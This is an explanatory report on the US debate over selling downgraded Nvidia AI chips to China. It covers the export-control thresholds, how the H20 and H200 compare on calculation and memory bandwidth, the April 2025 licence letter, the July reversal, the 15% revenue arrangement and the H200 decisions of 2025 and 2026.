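# The debate over selling downgraded Nvidia AI chips to China, from the H20 ban to the H200

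## The chips, the export rules and the decisions of 2025 and 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market for these processors, responded by designing weaker versions that fell just within the limits, and the US government then changed the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, the weakened chip it then offered in China. The administration reopened sales that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and in December 2025 it said it would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that Nvidia had not weakened. By mid-November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China as well.

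Nearly everyone in Washington who argues about these decisions wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. They disagree about whether selling chips to Chinese companies shrinks the American lead or protects it. Much of that disagreement is about practical questions, such as what a given chip can do and how many chips China can get without Nvidia's help.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that does the calculations needed to train and run AI models. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia developed for computer games. To draw a scene on a screen, a GPU does the same simple arithmetic for millions of dots at once. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, similarly needs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. In 2012 researchers at the University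 of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces Nvidia's turn towards AI to that success.

Developers use the chips to train AI models and to run them. A model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, the chips make a prediction, measure how wrong it was and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating this over trillions of words of text. Running the finished model is called inference. The numbers no longer change, and the chips use them to generate a reply to each question a fragment at a time.

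Training needs fast calculation and fast links between chips, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, because the chip must fetch the model's numbers repeatedly as it generates a reply. The distinction between training and inference has become less clear, because some training methods have a model attempt tasks and learn from its graded attempts, and generating those attempts is inference.

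"Compute" means the amount of calculation available, which depends on both the number of chips and the speed of each. If a training run takes 10,000 chips 100 days, a developer with 1,000 of the same chips would need about 1,000 days, close to three years, and rivals would have built better models long before then. A developer whose chips ran at half the speed could still finish in 100 days by linking 20,000 of them, though this would take more electricity and floor space and require moving more data between chips. So a cap on the speed of each chip limits a country's compute only if something also limits how many chips it can get.

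American officials think in volumes too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and applies export controls. It restricts overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes" of compute to Chinese companies, on the ground that computing power on that scale can train and run models useful for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (Readers who open the rule will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "artificial intelligence". A presidential order changed the term.)

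The chips are also scarce. Only a few companies can manufacture them, and ABC News lists two further bottlenecks: advanced packaging, the step that assembles the finished part, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. Demand far exceeds supply. According to ABC News, the International Energy Agency put the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. A chip sold to a Chinese buyer may therefore be one that an American buyer was waiting for, and the rule that later made H200 exports possible included supply conditions as well as security ones.

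### What an export licence is

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy help review applications. Most goods need no licence for most destinations. An AI chip bound for China needs one if its performance crosses a threshold set by BIS, so Nvidia makes downgraded chips that fall below it.

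American export rules apply even to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS's "foreign direct product" rules extend the licence requirement to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. The requirement also covers shipments from one foreign country to another (re-exports) and transfers between companies inside China.

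When BIS creates a licence requirement, it also announces how it will review applications, and that choice can matter more than the requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set a presumption of denial for most applications, citing the risk that buyers would use the items against American security or foreign policy interests. It made an exception for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. Officials would review those applications case by case, weighing the level of the technology, the customers and the factory's plans for complying with the rules.

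In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for exports to China and Macau that meet its conditions. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the change applied only to exports from the United States, while re-exports and exports from abroad stayed under a presumption of denial. A chip made in Taiwan therefore had to travel to the United States before it could go to China. The U.S. government collected a 25% tariff when the chip entered the country, and an independent laboratory tested it there.

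In April 2025 the government extended the licence requirement to the H20. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, but it works as one when licences are unlikely to be granted, and Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, reported that Nvidia could no longer export the chip to Chinese customers. Officials can easily reverse such a restriction by granting licences, without rewriting the threshold. Three months later, according to Becher (2025) in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration quietly assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments.

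### From the H100 to the H20

The Biden administration issued the first of the modern chip controls on 7 October 2022. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its citizens, and it noted China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It also pointed to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian and defence industries, which makes it hard to tell civilian customers from military ones. The licence requirement for chips covered every buyer in China, military or not.

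That rule applied to a chip only if it both calculated very fast and exchanged data with other chips very fast. Nvidia's leading products, the A100 and the newer H100, did both. To comply, Nvidia slowed the links between chips, left the calculating speed for AI work essentially unchanged, and legally sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. For many purposes, these chips were not much worse than the originals.

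BIS closed that route a year later. Its October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by their computing performance, including performance for a given area of silicon, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) kept the presumption of denial for China and applied it to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent wherever they operate, so that a subsidiary in another country could not simply order the chips instead. It adopted a presumption of approval for most other destinations that the rule newly covered.

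Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power than the H100 but large, fast memory. This made it weak for training but fairly good for inference. Analysts whom Lim cites estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024.

An early form of the argument for selling appears in the public comments on the first rule, which BIS answered in the second. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that if American companies withdrew, foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace theirs. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone and meant to keep them as focused as possible.

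The Biden administration's last move, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) still describes a long-term trend towards wider controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts".

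### The decisions in order

Both Washington and Beijing have to consent before an American chip reaches a Chinese data centre. In May 2026, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, Washington had cleared buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing had told its technology companies to wait and Nvidia had not delivered any chips. An American approval listed below therefore does not mean that a sale took place.

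| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US government requires a licence for the H20, halting sales to China. |
| July 2025 | The administration reverses course and tells Nvidia that H20 sales can resume. |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sell to China under the new licences. |
| Autumn 2025 | The administration refuses to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a proposed downgraded chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, H200 and H20. |
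| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. |
| 15 January 2026 | The BIS rule moving the H200 to case-by-case review takes effect. |
| 14 May 2026 | Reuters reports that Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says that it no longer ships licensed H200-generation chips to China. |
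| 19 November 2026 | A BIS rule on remote access takes effect, restricting the use of chips in other countries by Chinese companies over a network. |
| 3 December 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testifies before the Senate Banking Committee. |

Some H200s reached China between May and November. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from Hopper, the H200's generation, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She gave no reason for the halt, according to AsiaOne, and did not say whether it was permanent.

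Kress held the post because Huang had resigned a few days earlier. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, links his departure to scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diversion, which means moving controlled chips to an unlicensed buyer or country. Nvidia had reinstated Huang by the time of the hearing, where he told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In their opening remarks, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both accused Nvidia's side, or came close to accusing it, of putting profit before national security. The older dispute over whether to sell the chips to China at all underlay the questions about Huang's conduct.

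The lead-preservation case for denial is that advanced AI takes a great deal of compute, so the fewer chips China gets, the larger and longer-lasting the American lead in a technology with military as well as commercial uses. Scott said in the opening statement that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

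The argument for selling is that it locks Chinese developers in to Nvidia's technology. Once they build on its chips and on CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that much AI code depends on, they are hard for other companies to win over. Every sale also takes money and customers from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, while a ban gives those chipmakers a protected home market. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

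## How a chip is downgraded and what it can still do

To sell a downgraded chip without a licence, Nvidia has to reduce whatever kind of performance the export rules are based on. Since late 2023, that has been how fast a chip calculates, but not how fast it reads its own memory. Nvidia therefore gave the H20 about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but slightly faster memory. As a result, the H20 is slow to process a long document but can write a long answer at least as fast as the H100.

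### How the rules measure a chip

The legal measure of speed is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could in theory complete each second. The formula doubles it because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. A data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second already includes this doubling, so TPP is that figure times the bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this difference. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600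 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

The rules also use performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a density limit in October 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. If a maker splits a 600 mm² chip with a TPP of 6,000 into two 300 mm² chips, each has a TPP of 3,000, which is below the 4,800 limit. But each still has a density of 10, which is high enough to keep it subject to export controls.

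The 2023 thresholds catch a data-centre chip if it has any of the following:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92, need a licence. For chips that crossed only the lower lines, the October 2023 rule let exporters ship to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, provided it did not object. (The January 2026 rule on the H200 sets further limits of its own, which govern how officials review an application.)

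The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 296 trillion 8-bit ones. Both figures give a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its density also matters. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the silicon in the H100 and H200 an area of 814 mm². If the H20 uses the same silicon, its density is about 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. The large area helps because the rule counts all of the processor's silicon, including any circuits Nvidia has switched off. The same performance on less than 740 mm² of silicon would have exceeded the density limit.

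These H20 figures come from the trade press, not from a public Nvidia document. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists them, along with 96 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer reported finding specifications only on unofficial sites and was advised to try the sales team.

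Nvidia's H100 data sheet and H200 product page list headline speeds with "sparsity", a trick in which the chip skips calculations involving zeros. The export rule counts only ordinary, "dense" calculation, so those speeds need halving. For both chips, the advertised 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second becomes 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

Memory bandwidth appears in neither formula. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes American controls as capping both processing and bandwidth, but the control list's bandwidth limit applies to high-bandwidth memory sold by itself, not to memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia therefore did not have to reduce the H20's memory and chose not to.

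### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a prompt, the chip first processes the entire prompt, a stage called prefill. It can handle many tokens together, so it uses each of the model's numbers thousands of times per fetch from memory, and calculating speed limits how fast prefill runs. The chip then produces the reply one token at a time, a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip uses each number only once per fetch. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits the speed of decode, and most of the processor sits idle.

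A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), fills 70 GB of memory. It fits on one H20 or, tightly, on one 80 GB H100. This example assumes that one user sends a 10,000-token prompt and that both chips run at their peak rated performance.

Each token takes roughly two operations for every number in the model, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to 140 billion operations. The prompt as a whole takes 1,400 trillion. (This leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, which would add somewhat to both times.)

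- H20: 1,400 ÷ 296 = about 4.7 seconds to read the prompt
- H100: 1,400 ÷ 1,979 = about 0.7 seconds

For each token of the reply, the chip must read 70 GB from memory.

- H20: 70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB per second = 17.5 milliseconds per token, or 57 tokens a second
- H100: 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = about 21 milliseconds per token, or 48 tokens a second

The H100 starts its reply four seconds sooner, but the H20 generates each token faster. The H20 catches up after about 1,200 tokens and finishes a 5,000-token reply 13 seconds earlier. The part of this estimate based on memory bandwidth should be fairly accurate in practice, since *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that a simple program for reading memory reached 93–95% of the H200's advertised bandwidth. Programs fall further short of peak calculating speed, so both chips would take longer to read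 the prompt than estimated.

A commercial service, however, groups requests into a batch, so that each time the chip reads the model it produces one token for every user in the batch. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the model but only about half a millisecond to calculate one token, so it can serve about 37 users before adding more slows everyone down. The H100 can serve about 295, at which point it produces about 14,000 tokens a second in total, compared with a maximum of about 2,100 for the H20. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for a variant of the H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and finds that memory is the limit until the chip does about 214 operations for each byte it reads. The H20's specifications put its threshold at 37.

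Long conversations take away much of the H100's large advantage in running a busy service. For every earlier token in a conversation, the chip stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which it rereads to produce each new token. Users share the model, but each conversation needs its own cache. In a model built like Meta's Llama 70B, the cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 1.6 GB at 8 bits. An H100 needs half a millisecond to read that, about seven times as long as it needs for the calculation. Memory speed therefore limits the H100 however many such users it serves, and its maximum output drops to roughly 2,000 tokens a second, about the same as the H20's. Reaching even that rate takes several linked chips, because an H100 holding the whole model has only 10 GB to spare, enough for six of these conversations. An H20 has 26 GB to spare, enough for fifteen.

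A model's design also affects which chip performs better. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, note that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek use a technique that shrinks the cache by up to 93%. With a cache that small, calculating speed matters again, and the H100 performs better.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that opposes selling advanced chips to China, says without qualification in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. This is true for long replies and long conversations, but false for reading prompts and for large batches of short chats.

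### Six chips compared

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | TweakTown |
| H100 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | Nvidia |
| H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | Nvidia for speed, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* for bandwidth |
| B30A (proposed) | about 2,500 | about 30,000 | 4.0 | IFP, from press reports |
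| B300 | 4,500–5,000, depending on the server | 54,000–60,000 | 8.0 | IFP |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | about 12,000 | 3.2 | Zuo and colleagues for speed (implied by their results), IFP for bandwidth |

The B30A shows a different way to downgrade a chip. A B300 has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to the reports IFP relied on, the B30A would have had one die and four stacks. Everything would have been halved, including the price, so the B30A would not have had a particular weakness like the H20's.

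The TPP column exaggerates the gap between generations because the rule scores each chip on its best number format, and Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers while Hopper chips cannot. The B30A has nearly twice the TPP of the H200. At 8 bits, which far more developers were using than 4-bit when IFP wrote, it is about a quarter faster, and it has less memory bandwidth. In October 2025 IFP used TPP to call the B30A more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. At 8 bits it is a little over eight times as powerful. By December IFP was giving separate results for 4-bit and 8-bit work instead of relying on TPP alone.

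The 910C's speed is less certain. By its specifications, it has roughly three-quarters of the H200's processing power. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that in practice it performs 60% as well as an Nvidia chip, although he names the H100 in one place and the H200 in another. Results from Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, look better. They ran DeepSeek's R1 model on the 910C and measured 1,943 tokens a second per chip in the decode stage. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 on the H800, the earlier downgraded chip with the H100's calculating speed. But Huawei was running a benchmark on its own system, while DeepSeek's figure comes from a deployed service. Decode also puts the 910C at the least disadvantage, because its memory bandwidth is close to the H800's.

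### What an equally capable cluster costs

A buyer can make up for slower chips by linking more of them, so the relevant measure is the cost of the whole cluster for a given amount of calculation. IFP uses a cluster of B300s as its baseline. Based on data on 41 clusters from the research group Epoch AI, it attributes 71% of the cost to servers, 19% to the network between them and 10% to energy.

A cluster of B30As with the same total performance needs twice as many chips. IFP estimates that its servers would cost 1.1 times as much, its network twice as much and its energy 0.8 times as much:

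0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

That is the source of IFP's headline figure of "about 20%" extra. The estimate depends on the reported price of the B30A, about $22,500 compared with $53,000 for a B300, and on IFP's guess at the price of a complete server.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that an H200 cluster costs about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same computing power. An eight-chip B300 server does 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 server does 16 quadrillion, so the buyer needs 2.25 H200 servers to match each B300 server. At the rental prices IFP uses, $22.58 an hour for an H200 server and $41.24 for a B300 server, the H200 servers cost 1.23 times as much. The network costs 2.25 times as much and the energy about 1.5 times as much, which brings the total to roughly 1.45 times the cost of the B300 cluster. IFP expects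 the Chinese government to cover at least part of the difference.

IFP also gives a price of about $150,000 and a power draw of 4.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H20 server. By the same method, the H20's processing power is cut so deeply that it would take fifteen of these servers to match one B300 server. They would cost roughly six times as much, and the buyer would still have to get fifteen times as many chips to work together. The downgrade was therefore a real obstacle to training on the H20. An H200 buyer mostly faces a bigger bill, but must also find the extra chips, which the calculation assumes are available.

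The comparison also assumes that everyone trains with 8-bit numbers. If American developers learn to train well with 4-bit numbers, their B300s will become three times as fast, while H200s will gain nothing. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster would then cost five times as much as a B300 cluster for the same performance. In December 2025, IFP knew of no frontier developer training with 4-bit numbers at scale, but it expected their use to grow.

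### Nvidia's claim of a thirtyfold gain

Nvidia advertises a much larger gap. It says its GB200, a Blackwell system that links 72 chips, is 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference, but that figure depends on specific conditions. If it held for ordinary work, selling H200s to China would hardly matter. IFP challenged the claim by dividing out the effects of those conditions.

Nvidia ran the Blackwell chips with 4-bit numbers and the H200s with 8-bit ones, and IFP counts this difference as a factor of 2. Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot calculate in 4 bits, but they can store a model in 4 bits and convert the numbers before calculating. This halves the data the chip has to read, and reading takes most of the time in decode.

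Nvidia also chose a test that suits a system of 72 tightly linked chips. The test used a large "mixture-of-experts" model, which is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token, and it required fast replies. Spreading such a model over many chips makes them exchange data constantly. Nvidia supports H200s in tightly linked groups of only eight, and beyond that size their efficiency falls by a factor of 3.5. In Nvidia's results, the gain fell from 30 times to 5 when slow replies were allowed.

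The last adjustment is for price, because a Blackwell chip costs more than an H200. IFP puts the difference at a factor of 2.5 for inference.

IFP then calculates a realistic figure in two ways. If a Chinese buyer could link H200s in large groups, the combined adjustment is 2 × 3.5 × 2.5, or about 18, which reduces Blackwell's advantage per dollar to a factor of 1.7. If the buyer accepts slow replies, the combined adjustment is 2 × 6 × 2.5, or 30, which eliminates the advantage.

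The first route is rather favorable to the H200. Nvidia once advertised switches that could link 256 Hopper chips, but IFP concedes that such a system no longer appears to be on sale, and it only speculates that Chinese engineers could restore the feature. For large mixture-of-experts models running at normal commercial speeds, with H200s in groups of eight, experts told IFP to expect Blackwell to be 2.5 to 5 times better per dollar. Leading developers, including DeepSeek, use models of this type, so that range is probably the best guide to the H200's disadvantage in running a frontier chatbot, which is serious but far smaller than a factor of 30.

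### Reasoning models and agents

BIS set the 2023 thresholds with training in mind, writing that it was changing the limits to catch chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". A limit on calculating speed suits that aim. There was less reason to worry about a chip that could only run finished models, as long as running them meant producing short answers to short questions.

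Reasoning models increased the amount of decoding. Before answering, such a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, and longer chains tend to give better answers. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, does this repeatedly. How capable a developer's system is now depends partly on how much inference the developer can run. In the example above, the H20 overtakes the H100 when replies are longer than about 1,200 tokens.

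Agents also read a great deal, including web pages, program files and the output of their own tools, which puts the H20 at a disadvantage because it processes input slowly. Caching helps by letting a chip reuse stored results for text it has already processed. According to Zuo and colleagues, 56% of the input to DeepSeek's service was found in the cache.

Inference also matters for reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from its graded attempts. The developer adjusts the model after each round, but producing the attempts is ordinary decoding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, estimates that producing them takes 60–70% of total time in one common form of this training, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes this step as a growing bottleneck for frontier models.

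A developer can use different chips for the two halves of the job. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which one pool of chips produces the attempts and another, with more processing power, adjusts the model. The researchers, some of whom work for the Chinese AI company StepFun, mixed H800s with two cheaper and slower types of accelerator in the first pool. They moved the longest attempts to the chips with the most bandwidth, which raised output by up to 48% over the best existing method and cut the time taken by the slowest attempts by up to 64%. They did not test the H20, but it has more memory bandwidth than the H800 and would suit the long attempts.

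The H20 is still poorly suited to training work that takes enormous processing power, such as building a model from raw text or updating it during reinforcement learning. But a Chinese developer with some H800s for those jobs could use H20s for much of the rest, and each H20 would free a faster chip for work that needs it. The 2023 thresholds could not prevent this because they did not limit memory bandwidth. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it left the thresholds unchanged and told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a licence.

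## How Washington blocked the H20 and then allowed it for a share of revenue

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send H20s to China. Five days later officials said the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS announced no new rule, and the public learned of the change on 15 April from Nvidia's filing to investors.

### A licence requirement by letter

Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Under its regulations, BIS can tell a single company that a particular product needs a licence if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the product will be put to a prohibited use. The requirement binds the company at once, without a comment period. A company that objects is unlikely to win in court, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the law that judges use to review agency decisions.

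BIS had also first restricted the A100 and H100 by letter, in August 2022, and published a general rule about six weeks later. It published no such rule after the H20 letter in 2025, so other chipmakers and their customers had to infer the new limit from what the affected companies disclosed.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* describes the requirement as covering the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The requirement applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to companies with a parent in any of them. These terms restricted the strengths that Nvidia had left in the H20, and stopped it from cutting the calculating speed again and selling the same fast memory under a new name.

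Nvidia's description of the licence requirement gave no numbers, but the Financial Times reported that Intel, which also makes AI chips, had told its Chinese customers the thresholds. A chip needed a licence if it had at least 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 of the two combined. If those figures also applied to Nvidia, the limit was much stricter than Nvidia's description suggests, since the H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second.

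The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. Since 2022, American rules have restricted the supply of chips to Chinese supercomputers even when each chip falls below the performance thresholds. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can do 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, about half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. The trade press reports that the H20 can do 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 of them in that space would qualify, which is a modest cluster for companies that train large models.

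The think tank IFP wrote that Tencent had already put H20s into a data centre where it trained a large model, and that this was "very likely in breach" of the rules, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. If IFP was right, the existing rule was failing because BIS could not see what buyers did with chips that needed no licence. A licence requirement would at least make each buyer apply first.

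### What the letter cost

Nvidia first warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it could no longer sell and for parts it had promised to buy. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because the company found other uses for some of the materials (Nvidia, 2025). The charge reduced Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to 60.5% in the quarter that ended on 27 April. A year later, Nvidia reported a margin of 74.9% and attributed the improvement mainly to the absence of that charge.

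The write-down covered only stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter when the letter arrived, and it said the letter prevented another $2.5 billion of shipments before the quarter ended. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue the next quarter. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, complained on the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the remaining stock, and said the chip had no market outside China.

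She was wrong about the market. In the next quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the write-down.

The government also restricted the MI308, a chip that Nvidia's rival AMD had designed for China. AMD (2025) recorded about $800 million in charges. Without them, it would have made an operating profit for the quarter instead of an operating loss of $134 million. Nvidia lost more money, but AMD, a much smaller company, lost more relative to its size.

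### The reversal of July 2025

Huang had been lobbying the president since before the letter. On 9 April, the American broadcaster NPR reported that the White House had shelved its plans to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. That same day, the government notified Nvidia that BIS was restricting the chip. Huang kept lobbying, and in May he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years.

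He met Trump again in July and then flew to Beijing. Nvidia's announcement of the trips described the Washington meeting as a discussion of American jobs, domestic manufacturing and leadership in AI. In the same announcement, Nvidia said that H20 sales would resume and that the government had assured it licences would be granted. It also introduced another, weaker processor for China that it called fully compliant with the rules.

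Meanwhile, American and Chinese negotiators were trying to end a trade war. On 4 April, in response to Trump's tariffs, China had begun requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets made from them. Car and weapons makers depend on these magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva that month. After China was slow to release the magnets, they negotiated again in London in June.

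Officials gave different accounts of whether the H20 was part of these talks. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that chips were not being exchanged for rare earths. In July, after the reversal, he told Bloomberg that the H20 controls had been "a negotiating chip" in both Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had sent the letter, also said the resumption was part of the agreement on magnets. Fortune (2025) described the reversal as part of the trade truce.

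Lutnick also gave a reason unrelated to magnets, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Either argument could justify sales without a trade deal, but both would have applied equally well in April. Neither man explained why the risk of the chips being used in Chinese supercomputers no longer justified blocking sales. The magnets were the only part of the official explanation that had changed between April and July, which makes Bessent's later account more believable than his earlier one.

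### The protests and the administration's answer

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July. He argued that the Commerce Department had been right to restrict the H20 and should keep doing so, because the chip was far better than anything China could make in quantity. He pointed to Tencent's use of H20s for training and asked for a briefing.

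Ten days later, twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, sent Lutnick a longer objection. They called the reversal a "strategic misstep" and disputed the claim that the H20 was out of date, noting that it ran trained models well. They expected the Chinese military to benefit. They also warned that making H20s would use up scarce manufacturing capacity that American customers needed, and that reopening sales would lead Beijing to think the controls were negotiable.

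The administration replied mostly through interviews, in which officials repeated that the H20 was old and that Huawei had a similar chip. In August, Trump called the H20 "obsolete". This was a weak answer because, although the H20 was slow at calculation, the government had restricted it only three months earlier because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth. By the letter's measure, the H20 was close to the H100.

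The claim about Huawei was harder to dismiss because Huawei's best chip calculated much faster than the H20. The critics' stronger argument was that a good Chinese chip does not replace an American one if factories cannot make enough of it.

### Fifteen per cent

Nvidia waited several weeks for the promised licences. Huang visited the White House again on 6 August, and BIS started issuing the licences within days. The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips.

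On 11 August, Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% in return for approval and Huang had talked him down to 15%. He said the money was for the country, not for himself, and that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip on similar terms.

Nobody published an agreement. The day after Trump described the deal, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Bessent was already calling the arrangement a trial that the government might extend to other industries.

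Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold $12 billion worth of H20s in 2024. At that rate, a 15% share would have brought the government $1.8 billion a year. The deal was worth taking for Nvidia because it had already written off most of its H20 inventory and would keep 85% of the revenue from any sales.

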